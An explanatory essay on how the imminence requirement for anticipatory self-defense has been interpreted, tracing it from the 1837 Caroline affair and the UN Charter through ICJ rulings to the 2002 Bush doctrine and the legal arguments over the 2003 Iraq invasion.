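# How states have stretched the imminence requirement for anticipatory self-defense since 2002

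## What does international law say about striking first?

International law forbids states to use force against one another unless the UN Security Council authorizes it or they are acting in self-defense. Governments invoke self-defense for almost every military action they take on their own. A state under attack may clearly fight back. The argument over whether a state may strike before it is attacked, and how early, is older than the UN, and the UN Charter did not end it. Many states accept that a country may strike first if an attack on it is imminent, but since 2002 they have argued over what counts as "imminent".

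### The Charter rules

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organization, bars members from the "threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter leaves most dangers to the fifteen-member Security Council, which decides under Article 39 whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Council may then order sanctions or, if those would not be enough, military action. Such a decision takes nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

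Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs", but only until the Security Council has done what is necessary to keep the peace. "Collective" means that other states may defend an attacked state that asks for help.

Not every use of force is an armed attack. In *Article 51*, a chapter of a commentary on the UN Charter, Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) defend this gap between Article 2(4), which bans the use of force, and Article 51, which allows self-defense against an armed attack. On their reading, a small border shooting violates Article 2(4), but the victim state may respond only with force on its own territory, with peaceful measures, or by going to the Security Council. They admit that this leaves some victims without full protection, but they accept it because a right to answer every border incident with a cross-border strike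 could turn small clashes into wars.

Two more conditions come from customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it. Necessity means that a state may use force only if no peaceful means would stop the attack. Proportionality limits that force to what is needed to end the attack. A defender may therefore use much more force than the attacker did, and may pursue invading troops back across the border, if nothing less would end the attack. Revenge, punishment and deterrence are not lawful purposes, although Nolte and Randelzhofer accept that a state may also have such motives. Both conditions are harder to meet for a state that strikes first, because it must prove what the other side was going to do, whereas the need for force is easy to show after an invasion.

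Finally, a state that uses force in self-defense has a procedural duty to report it to the Security Council immediately, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, held in 1986 that a missing report may suggest that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defense. States have sent more reports since. The letters are also useful because governments commit themselves to a legal argument in them.

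### The burning of the *Caroline*

The usual test for striking first comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In late 1837, during a rebellion against British rule in Canada, insurgents, many of them American, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, brought them men and weapons from the New York shore. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river, boarded the ship at its dock in Schlosser, New York, set it on fire and sent it adrift toward Niagara Falls. One American, Amos Durfee, was killed. Some accounts report more deaths, but according to James Green's review of Craig Forcese's 2018 history, *Destroying the Caroline*, it is unclear whether anyone else was killed.

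Washington, which was neutral in the rebellion, protested. Henry Fox, the British envoy, replied that the ship was "piratical". *Impasse*, a chapter of that history by Forcese, describes the evidence Britain produced from a captured American, who swore he had heard the ship's watch tell the crew to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day. In 1838 Sir George Arthur wrote to London that the American authorities "were either unable or unwilling to prevent aggression against Canada". Lawyers now use the phrase "unable or unwilling" about strikes on terrorist groups. The affair nearly led to war. New York tried a British subject, Alexander McLeod, for murder over the raid, and a jury acquitted him. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) reports that in the fall of 1841 the American general Winfield Scott put the risk of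 war at 50 percent, a figure that may be too high.

Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, set out the legal test in a letter to Fox in April 1841. On July 27, 1842, he repeated it to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle the dispute. Ashburton accepted the test, but the two men never agreed on whether the raid had met it.

### Webster's formula, phrase by phrase

Webster wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call this the Caroline standard.

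"Instant" means that the need to act exists now and next month will be too late. "No moment for deliberation" is also about time but is stricter, since a government with a week to consult its allies, or nowadays to call the Security Council, has time to deliberate. "Leaving no choice of means" concerns alternatives, which in 1837 might have included demanding that Washington stop the ship or planning to seize it once it entered Canadian waters. "Overwhelming" describes the weight of the danger and is the term closest to certainty, since a merely possible danger is not overwhelming. But the formula sets no level of proof. Certainty is mainly addressed by the words that introduce the formula, "It will be for that Government to show", which put the burden of proof on the state that used force. Nolte and Randelzhofer think that burden has to be heavy for the exception to stay narrow.

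Much of the later argument depends on what these words describe. They all describe the *necessity* of acting, not the attack, and "imminent" is not among them. The two usually coincide, because the last chance to stop an attack usually comes shortly before it. But if a defender's only chance comes a year before the attack, one can argue that the need to act is instant while the attack is still remote. A lawyer who wants a wider rule will therefore focus on how urgent the need to act is, while one who wants a narrower rule will focus on the time left before the attack.

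Webster also limited how much force Britain could use. Britain had to have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", and the act had to be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". The modern rules of necessity and proportionality come from this passage, and Green considers them arguably the affair's most important legacy.

Taken literally, the standard is nearly impossible to meet. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) notes that Michael Doyle could find virtually no use of force in history that satisfies it. Webster, who wrote it, was arguing for the injured side and had every reason to make the test strict. The US government was less demanding when Americans were the ones crossing a border. It had justified incursions into Spanish Florida in 1817–18 on the ground that Spain was failing to restrain enemies who sheltered there. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines*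 (2020) contrasts Webster's words with a note in which Acting Secretary of State Dickins told Mexico's envoy that the United States might occupy passes beyond the frontier to stop Indian raids. Dickins wrote that such an occupation "needs no justification but the necessity which led to it".

The *Caroline* is an awkward precedent for striking first because Britain did not strike first. Navy Island, where the insurgents were based, had been Canadian territory since 1783, although a number of books wrongly place it on the American side or run the border through it, as *The case of Alexander McLeod* points out. The insurgents had therefore already invaded Canada, and they had shelled its shore and boats. Forcese therefore sees the raid as "an effort to degrade a weeks-old attack", and Waxman, who quotes the phrase, acknowledges having described the incident wrongly in the past. Contemporaries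 also argued over the merits of the raid, often along national lines. In *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese quotes Robert Phillimore's 1842 defense of the raid, which rests on the guns already firing from the island.

Green keeps a little of the traditional view because the ship was tied up for the night, with one attack arguably over and the next not begun. He also suggests that the formula may no longer depend on its original facts, and that lawyers can use it for imminent attacks whatever happened in 1837. That seems to describe what lawyers do. But the raid targeted a private group in a friendly country whose government had not attacked anyone, so applying the formula to a hostile state's army or missiles already extends it.

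### Nuremberg

The formula reached a court after the Second World War. At Nuremberg, where the victorious Allies tried the leaders of Nazi Germany, defense counsel argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing there. The tribunal's answer, which a United Nations historical review of aggression sets out, was that only the Caroline standard could justify preventive action on foreign territory. (It misquoted the standard slightly.)

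The tribunal then examined the German documents. Admiral Raeder's memorandum of October 1939 was headed "Gaining of Bases in Norway" and did not mention forestalling anyone. On March 13, 1940, less than a month before the invasion, General Jodl wrote in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse", according to the page of the judgment reproduced on the history site PHDN. The tribunal concluded that Germany had planned the attack at most to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", not to forestall an "imminent Allied landing", and that this was not enough to justify the invasion.

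Counsel also argued that Germany alone could judge whether it needed to act. The tribunal rejected this too, reasoning that international law can be enforced only if someone other than the state claiming self-defense can eventually investigate the claim and rule on it.

The Nuremberg judgment on Germany's invasion of Norway is the best judicial authority for an imminence test, but its admirers tend to overlook that the invasion took place in 1940, five years before the UN Charter existed. The judgment is good evidence of what the law was then, but it cannot settle whether the right to act against an imminent attack survived Article 51.

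### Two readings of Article 51

On a strict reading of the UN Charter, the right of anticipatory self-defense did not survive, and a state may defend itself only once an armed attack has begun. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and those words would add little if the right also covered attacks that have not occurred. The Charter's drafters also used the word "threat" in Article 2(4) and in Article 39, where it opens the way to Security Council action, but not in Article 51. On this reading, the Council deals with threats, and a state that is attacked may respond on its own until the Council steps in.

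On May 20, 1945, during the negotiations over the UN Charter, State Department Legal Adviser Green Hackworth observed to the American delegation that the draft greatly qualified the right of self-defense by limiting it to an armed attack. Harold Stassen, an influential delegate, replied that this was "intentional and sound", according to Just Security's *The United Nations Charter at 75*. One delegation's private minutes are weak evidence of what the other signatories thought they were signing. But another American adviser, Leo Pasvolsky, told the other major powers that the US text would limit self-defense to armed attack, and nobody contradicted him, which is stronger evidence. Some governments still held this view long afterward, when the UN debated how to define aggression. Thirteen states proposed a text that would have allowed self-defense only when an armed attack had occurred, according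 to the United Nations' *Article 51*, a survey of UN practice.

The text reflects a worry that states would abuse a right to strike first. Imminence cannot be measured objectively, so in practice the state that wants to strike decides whether the test is met. If two frightened states both have that right, each may rush to strike before the other does.

The rival reading relies on the word "inherent". Its supporters argue that an inherent right is one states had before the treaty, and that in 1945 this right included defense against imminent attack, as the Caroline letters and Nuremberg show. If nothing in the Charter impairs that right, they say, Article 51 merely names the clearest case for using it. The drafting record also gives this reading some support. The US draft of May 1945 in the State Department records already contained the phrase "inherent right", and in June a committee at the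 conference reported that the use of arms in legitimate self-defense "remains admitted and unimpaired". Neither passage mentions timing, however. Nolte and Randelzhofer read "inherent" more narrowly, as showing that countries outside the UN also have the right. They add that the older right was so vague that reviving it in full would again permit much of the force the Charter was meant to abolish.

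The Charter's purpose supports a narrow right to act first better than its wording does. The Charter exists to stop aggression, and some attacks will do irreversible damage unless they are stopped beforehand. A rule that required a government to wait until it was attacked would protect the aggressor, and few governments would obey it. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept such a right for this reason, even though they find the Caroline standard hard to square with the wording of Article 51. Some state practice also supports it. In 1967, after Egypt had massed forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a first strike, and Deeks notes that the strike met little criticism at the UN.

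The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ian Brownlie, a leading advocate of the strict reading, conceded that a state may sometimes use force against offensive operations that have not yet resulted in an attack. Few people would deny that a state may shoot down an incoming missile. So part of the dispute is about when an attack "occurs". By 2015, Deeks described the strict reading as a minority view. States themselves have reached no consensus, and the International Court of Justice has left the question open.

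### Anticipatory and preventive self-defense

Suppose a country's satellites show its neighbor fueling missiles, and its spies obtain an order to fire them at dawn. The country destroys the launchers at midnight. This is anticipatory self-defense, the use of force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun.

Now suppose the neighbor has only started to build a factory that could produce such missiles in five years, and its president gives hostile speeches. Bombing the building site would be preventive self-defense, the use of force against a danger that may lead to an attack later. The attack may never come, because the factory may fail, the president may lose office, or the two countries may make a deal.

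The wider reading of Article 51 lets a state strike first when an attack is about to happen. Very few lawyers think it permits bombing a weapons facility that is still being built, and Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was condemned partly because it looked preventive. Deeks quotes Matthew Waxman's explanation for this limit, which is that waiting until a specific attack is about to happen makes the defender exhaust peaceful means first and gives the adversary's real intentions time to show. A state that fears a more distant danger can lawfully use force if the Security Council authorizes it, and the Council can do so against a mere threat to the peace. The veto makes that route unreliable, which is a large part of why governments look for another.

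Deeks places a third category, "pre-emptive" self-defense, between the two. It applies to a concrete course of action that will shortly turn into an attack. For example, a state might have hard intelligence that the owner of nuclear weapons stored in another country is about to hand them to terrorists. Its case for bombing the store would then be pre-emptive. If it had only a general fear that the owner might hand them over someday, its case would be preventive. Governments use "pre-emptive" more loosely, for almost any point on the scale.

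### How the rule could change

The law on self-defense can change from what it meant in 1945. The parties to a treaty can reinterpret it through later practice, if the practice shows that they agree on the new interpretation. Custom changes when enough states act in a new way and regard it as lawful. Both kinds of change require the agreement of other states, so a militarily powerful state can't change the law on its own by breaking it. If a government justifies a strike with a new legal theory and other states reject that theory, the law stays the same and their protests become evidence for the old rule.

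Nolte and Randelzhofer set an especially high bar for reinterpreting Article 51, because the whole system of collective security depends on it. A new reading must become "generally accepted" or an "established practice". It is not enough for a state or group of states to assert it after one or more incidents while others fail to oppose it quickly, clearly or in great numbers. Nolte and Randelzhofer also trace much of the dispute over Article 51 to disagreement about how international law is made. A lawyer who gives most weight to what militarily active states do can derive a different rule from the same strikes than one who gives most weight to what the majority of states will endorse.

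A government can also stretch the imminence requirement without openly challenging it, by bombing a distant danger and calling it "imminent". If enough other governments go along with the label, the meaning of the word changes while the rule appears to stay the same.

States often acquiesce in a strike only by staying silent, and silence is poor evidence that they consider it lawful. On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building near al Kibar in Syria that the CIA later identified as a nearly complete nuclear reactor. Syria was some time away from producing material for a bomb and further from having one, so the strike fell far short of the Caroline standard. Hardly any government commented. Deeks considers whether states had begun to see nuclear dangers differently, but also lists other explanations: Syria was out of favor, it had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help, and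 the CIA made a strong public case that the reactor was meant for weapons. Those facts do not seem to fully explain why the reaction differed from that in 1981, but Deeks still declines to treat one case as proof that the law had changed. The public record looks the same whether a government stays quiet because it thinks a strike was lawful, is relieved that the reactor is gone, does not want to quarrel with Israel or Washington, or is unsure what happened.

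## Has the International Court of Justice ruled on striking first?

In its main rulings on self-defense since 1986, the International Court of Justice has not decided whether a state may use force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. It expressly set the question aside in 1986 and 2005. But it has ruled on what counts as an armed attack, who must prove one and how necessary a response must be, and a state that struck first would have to satisfy those rulings too.

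### Two refusals to answer

The International Court of Justice did not decide whether a state may strike first in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States in April 1984 over its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Sandinista government, and had also accused people paid by the United States of mining its ports. The United States called its actions collective self-defense on behalf of El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of arming guerrillas. In paragraph 194, the Court observed that both sides relied only on the right to respond to an attack that had already occurred. Neither had raised the issue of responding to an "imminent threat of armed attack", so the Court "expresses no view on that issue".

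In the next paragraph, however, the judges wrote that a state's right of individual self-defense depends on its "having been the victim of an armed attack". Read alone, that sentence seems to rule out striking first. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel (1986), argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* that any such conclusion would be *obiter dictum*, a remark unnecessary to the decision and therefore less authoritative. He also thought it wrong, and refused to read Article 51 as if it allowed self-defense "if, and only if, an armed attack occurs".

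Schwebel took his reasons from the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had argued in 1952 that the drafters added Article 51 to clarify the position of mutual defense pacts, particularly one among the American states, and not to define each state's own right. Earlier treaties against war had not mentioned self-defense, and lawyers had assumed that the right survived them. Waldock's example was a Danish or Swedish use of force to prevent the illegal arrest of a fishing boat in the Baltic. That example concerns force too minor to be an armed attack, not timing, so the argument helps anticipatory self-defense only indirectly, by supporting the wider reading of Article 51. Schwebel conceded that the issue was open to "more than one substantial view".

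The question came up again in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan troops had been fighting rebels in eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent, which ended by August 8, 1998 at the latest. They stayed and took towns and airports hundreds of kilometers from Uganda's border. On September 11, 1998, Uganda's High Command adopted a document that listed five "legitimate security interests" for the operation. When Congo sued, Uganda insisted that it had not been using force against an anticipated attack. In paragraph 143 of its judgment, the Court quoted its words from 1986 and again expressed no view on the issue.

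The Court still commented on Uganda's reasons for using force. Uganda's High Command had not mentioned any armed attack that had already occurred, and the Court called the security needs it listed "essentially preventative". Uganda wanted to deny Sudan the use of Congolese territory, keep Congo's political vacuum from harming Uganda, prevent attacks by "genocidal elements" and guard against "irresponsible threats of invasion". Only the fifth aim, neutralizing dissident groups that Congo and Sudan had been helping, responded to anything already done. The Court had found in paragraph 119 that these objectives did not fit the concept of self-defense. In paragraph 148 it added that Article 51 allows force only within strict limits and does not let a state use force to protect wider security interests as it perceives them, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council.

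These remarks carry some weight, but Uganda's self-defense claim failed on another ground. The attacks it cited came from a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, and Uganda could not prove that Congo's government was involved. *Declaration by Judge Koroma* (2005) finds this result consistent with Article 51 and the Court's earlier cases. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (2005), written by the judge Uganda appointed for this case, calls the ruling on self-defense mistaken and the treatment of the evidence uneven.

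### When a state's survival is at stake

Between those two judgments, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It requested an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question rather than settling a dispute between states. In paragraph 97 of its 1996 opinion, and again in the formal conclusions, the Court declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put its "very survival" at stake. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* records that the judges split seven to seven on that conclusion and that the President's casting vote carried it. According to *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, all fourteen wrote separately, a sign of how far apart they were.

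This passage offers little support for striking first, even at a mortal danger. The General Assembly had asked about a weapon, not about when a state may use force. An extreme circumstance *of self-defense* also presupposes that the state already has the right to defend itself, and the Court did not explain when that right begins. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for the conclusion, had in mind a last resort for a state that had already been attacked with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or by other means that threatened its existence.

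The dissenters objected on other grounds. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argues that if nuclear weapons are ever lawful, necessity and proportionality already confine them to cases where a state's survival is at stake, which would mean the Court had left open the only case that mattered. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996) finds some support in fifty years of state practice for the legality of nuclear weapons, and "profoundly" disagrees with the Court's main holding.

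### Proof, gravity and necessity

The Court's fullest treatment of evidence concerns the Iran-Iraq war, when both sides were laying mines in the Persian Gulf and the US Navy was escorting merchant ships there. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six crew members. Three days later, American destroyers attacked two Iranian oil platforms. The following April, the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and ten sailors were injured. The United States responded by attacking two more platform complexes, in an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. It reported both actions to the Security Council in Article 51 letters. Its lawyers later argued that force had been "the only option left" to prevent further Iranian attacks, but they based the right to use force on attacks that had already happened.

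In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice (2003, paras. 51, 57) put the burden of proof on the United States. The United States had to show that Iran had attacked it and that the attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks. Its case failed if the evidence did not establish that Iran, rather than Iraq, had fired the missile at issue.

The United States failed to prove that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine. The judges found the satellite images of the alleged launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer reported seeing the missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later, and its English and Arabic versions differed. Three months before the missile strike, Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States if it did not "leave the region", but in paragraph 60 the Court found this "evidently not sufficient" to show that Iran was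 behind any later attack. The evidence about the mine was stronger, because serial numbers on mines found nearby matched those on an Iranian vessel. In paragraph 71 the Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

The Court also considered whether the incidents were serious enough to count as an armed attack. In paragraph 64 it assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all the 1987 incidents, and still did not find that together they amounted to one. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, and the United States had not established that the mine that damaged another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, was meant for American ships. In paragraph 72, however, the Court left open the possibility that mining a single warship might be enough.

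The United States had asked for a "measure of discretion" in judging what its security required. In paragraph 73 the Court replied that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion, much as the Nuremberg tribunal had refused to let Germany alone judge whether it needed to act. The Court looked instead at the conduct of the United States, which did not suggest that the platforms had to be destroyed. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity".

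The article *The Oil Platforms Case* criticizes the Court for dealing inadequately with the law of self-defense in its first judgment on the merits of a self-defense dispute since 1986.

The next year the Court considered who must carry out an attack for the right of self-defense to apply. The General Assembly had asked about the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, which Israel defended partly as self-defense. In paragraph 139 of *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* (2004), the Court described Article 51 as covering an "armed attack by one State against another State". Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state, and they came from territory that Israel controlled, so the Court held that Article 51 did not apply. A brief arguing Israel's side in the legal magazine JUSTICE calls the paragraph ambiguous and quotes Judge Higgins's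 objection that she could not understand why an occupying power "loses the right to defend its own civilian citizens". A barrier is a precaution against future attacks, so the judges could have discussed when self-defense may begin, but they did not.

### Why the question stays open

The Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. Congo also sued Rwanda, whose troops had fought in the same war as Uganda's. Congo offered eleven grounds for jurisdiction, and the Court rejected all of them in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo (New Application)* (2006). The Court therefore never ruled on Rwanda's use of force, although it had ruled on Uganda's.

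Consent also limits what the judges may decide once they have a case. The United States had excluded disputes arising under multilateral treaties from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so in 1986 the Court could apply customary international law but not the UN Charter. In *Oil Platforms*, it could examine self-defense only because a 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States allowed each side to take measures "necessary" for its essential security. Neither basis for jurisdiction remains, because the United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its general acceptance, and its withdrawal from the 1955 treaty took effect in 2019.

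A state that has consented to the Court's jurisdiction may still refuse to take part in a case. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case in January 1985, after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, and filed nothing on the merits. Jennings (1986), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings*, disagreed with several of the Court's findings but shared its regret at the American absence, which he thought particularly unfortunate in a case with such complicated facts. The absence also left nobody in the courtroom with much reason to argue for a wider right of self-defense.

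States that do appear before the Court have good reason to plead a past attack, because Article 51 plainly covers one, whereas pleading anticipation means admitting that no attack had occurred when they used force. Uganda's generals had written a forward-looking plan, but its lawyers defended the operation as a response to past raids. A government may also change its argument between using force and defending it in court. Rigaux (2003) pointed out in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Rigaux* that the United States first justified its attacks on the platforms as self-defense and later relied mainly on the 1955 treaty, though it never fully dropped the original claim.

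The judges also tend to decide no more than they need to, though not consistently. In paragraph 147 of the Congo judgment, having found that Uganda had no right of self-defense against Congo, they saw "no need" to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Yet in the same paragraph they remarked that seizing distant airports and towns did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids. In *Oil Platforms* they examined self-defense before asking whether the United States had breached the treaty at all, an order that Ochoa Ruiz and Salamanca (2018) describe as controversial. They then rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not breached the treaty's protection of commerce, so they could have decided the case without discussing self-defense. Since a majority can usually find a way to discuss the use of force when it wants to, the Court's silence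 on imminent attack looks at least partly deliberate. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on that point without any state's consent, but it did not raise the point in its requests about nuclear weapons and the Israeli barrier.

### How much room is left

One can read the Court's silence as leaving room for anticipatory self-defense. The Court twice set the issue aside, and there would have been no issue to set aside if Article 51 obviously barred all force before an attack. It also held in 1986 that the Charter and customary law do not overlap exactly, so a customary right could be wider than the words of Article 51. The judges have also been reluctant to assume that states gave up part of the right without saying so. In paragraph 30 of the nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) refused to infer that environmental treaties had taken away a state's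 right of self-defense, although a state must consider environmental damage when it judges what is necessary and proportionate.

The opposite view is that the Court's other rulings leave such a right almost no practical use. Suppose a country destroys its neighbor's missile launchers at midnight because it has a stolen copy of the neighbor's order to fire them at dawn. A missile salvo is plainly grave enough to be an armed attack. But the country would have to use satellite images and the stolen order to prove that an attack that never happened had been imminent. The Court has found satellite images and matching serial numbers inadequate evidence even for explosions that had happened. The judges would also give the country no benefit of the doubt on necessity, and would ask whether it had tried anything else first.

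That comparison is a little unfair to the country with the stolen order. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court had to work out who had fired the missile and laid the mine, while here everyone knows whose launchers they are and the dispute is about intention and timing. A government could conceivably win if it had good intelligence and was willing to show it to the judges. The Court has probably left anticipatory self-defense legally possible but very hard to prove.

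The legal case for preventive self-defense is much weaker, because the Court set aside only the question of responding to an *imminent* threat of armed attack. Its remarks about Uganda weigh clearly against using force to counter more distant dangers.

In paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state that appears to break a rule, but defends itself by invoking an exception within that rule, confirms the rule rather than weakening it, whether or not the exception covers what the state did. A government that justifies a strike by calling a distant danger "imminent" therefore helps to confirm that imminence is required. The Court has never said how close an attack must be to qualify.

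## What did the 2002 Bush doctrine claim, and how was it received?

On September 20, 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, the administration of President George W. Bush published the National Security Strategy, a 33-page policy paper for Congress that gave the administration's view of how close an attack must be to justify self-defense. PBS (2002) reported that day that the paper summarized a doctrine that would support a possible campaign to oust the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. The administration called the doctrine "preemption", but much of it concerns dangers that are not imminent in any ordinary sense, so it is largely a doctrine of preventive self-defense.

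### The argument of the 2002 strategy

*Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* (the White House's Chapter V) begins with deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The White House thought deterrence had worked in the Cold War because the Soviet Union avoided risks and both sides saw nuclear weapons as a last resort. It expected deterrence to work less well against "rogue states", its label for governments that brutalize their own people, ignore international law, sponsor terrorism and seek weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical), and it discussed Iraq and North Korea by name. It argued that the leaders of such states gamble with their people's lives and want these weapons to intimidate their neighbors and keep the United States from interfering. It considered terrorists even harder to deter, because they seek martyrdom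 and have no state to retaliate against.

The White House said that lawyers had often accepted a first strike only against an imminent threat, which usually meant "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces". It argued that terrorists and rogue states know they would lose a conventional war, so they would use weapons that they can hide, deliver covertly and set off without warning. The United States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies' abilities and aims.

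Finally, the White House argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction and the stronger the case for striking first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

This reasoning resembles a calculation of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the damage it would do. By that measure, a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill a million people counts as much as a certain attack that would kill ten thousand. The White House gave no figures and set no minimum probability, so even a very small chance of an attack could justify force if the feared damage were large enough.

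The strategy did include some limits. The United States would not use force against every emerging threat, would act only to remove a "specific threat", and would improve its intelligence and consult its allies. The White House also warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but gave no test for distinguishing preemption from aggression. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger objected that month to principles that would give every nation "an unfettered right of pre-emption against its own definition of threats". A member of the House of Lords put his remark to the British government, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament.

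### What happened to Webster's formula

Webster had required a necessity that was "instant". A government that does not know when an attack will come can rarely show that, and the 2002 strategy required only a gathering danger. The strategy also dropped Webster's requirement that there be "no moment for deliberation". The White House promised to "always proceed deliberately, weighing the consequences of our actions", which is sensible policy, but a government with time to do so would fail Webster's test. The strategy reduced his third requirement, "no choice of means", to a preference. The chapter lists diplomacy, arms control and export controls alongside force, but the White House did not say that they had to fail first.

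The Bush doctrine relied mainly on the "overwhelming" part of Webster's test, because it argued from how terrible an attack would be. Webster had also put the burden of proof on the government that used force, and the closest the White House came to accepting that burden was a promise that its reasons would be "clear". Proportionality was the requirement the doctrine preserved best, by promising that the force would be "measured".

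The White House was right that an attack can come without visible warning. No army gathered before September 11, and a rule that required a visible mobilization would be useless against a hidden bomb. But the Caroline standard does not mention mobilization. Troop movements are one kind of evidence that an attack is near, and a lawyer can accept other kinds without changing the rule.

The harder problem is that the White House's wording about "uncertainty" over the time of an attack covers two different situations. In the first, a terrorist group has built a bomb and chosen a city, and the defender knows everything except the date. That attack may well be imminent. In the second, a hostile government wants such a bomb but hasn't built one or decided to use it, so the date is uncertain because there may never be an attack. A frightened government with poor intelligence can easily mistake one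 situation for the other.

### The legal case for invading Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq on March 19, 2003, with help from Britain and Australia. Iraq had not attacked the United States, so the invasion looked like the first use of the new doctrine. But in its letter to the Security Council the next day, the United States argued that existing Council resolutions authorized the war.

The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* records that President Bush also claimed a right to use force in self-defense under Article 51, given the "nature and type of threat posed by Iraq". The United States did not, however, ask the Security Council to accept preemption as the legal basis for the war.

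The argument from the resolutions started with Resolution 678, which authorized states to use "all necessary means" to force Iraq out of Kuwait after its 1990 invasion and restore peace in the area. In 1991, Resolution 687 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. American and British lawyers reasoned that the ceasefire had only suspended the authorization, so a serious enough breach would revive it. Both governments had relied on this "revival argument" when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. On November 8, 2002, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach", gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

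The allies disagreed about who could decide that Iraq had missed this opportunity. Britain thought only the Council could judge whether a breach was serious enough to end the ceasefire. The United States thought any member state could establish the breach as a matter of fact. Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, knew of no other state that shared the American view. He set out the dispute in a secret opinion of March 7, 2003, which the Guardian later published as *Full text* (2005).

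Both sides could cite the wording of Resolution 1441. It required the Council to meet and "consider" the situation after a further breach. France and Russia had tried and failed to make it require a new decision, so supporters of the war concluded that no second resolution was necessary. Their opponents pointed out that the resolution also sent any further breach back to the Council "for assessment", which would make little sense if the Council had nothing left to decide. Goldsmith found the text unclear and, according to JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice [UK AG]* (2005), advised that a second resolution authorizing force would be the safest course. The Council never adopted one, but on March 17 Goldsmith told Parliament that the three existing resolutions together authorized the war.

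Goldsmith acknowledged that few academic commentators accepted the revival argument. Right or wrong, the argument concerns the Security Council's powers, not the meaning of "imminent", so the invasion is a poor precedent for preventive self-defense even though it looks like the most prominent example.

Taft and Buchwald (2003), two State Department lawyers, defended the war in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* that July. They wrote that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it", but that few people would criticize a strike on an enemy's weapons program in the middle of a war. On this approach, the legality of preemption depends on the circumstances. This is more cautious than the 2002 strategy because it rules out force against a purely speculative danger.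 The wartime example also applies to Iraq if one believes that the 1991 ceasefire had only paused an existing war.

The administration also had practical reasons to prefer a more familiar legal argument. *Letting the Exception Prove the Rule* (2003), an essay published in *Ethics & International Affairs* just before the invasion, doubts that international law constrained Bush himself. But it points out that many allies were reluctant to join a war they could not reasonably justify in law, and that an invasion would be difficult without bases and airspace in countries such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Germany and Canada.

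### How Britain answered

Britain, America's main ally in the war, did not adopt its doctrine. In November 2002, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government supported the new strategy. Baroness Symons replied for the government that Britain supported force "pre-emptively where an attack is imminent", a much narrower right than the one the White House described with the same word. She said this applied as much to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction as to older threats. When asked about Kissinger's criticism, she replied that American policy was a matter for the American government, according to Hansard.

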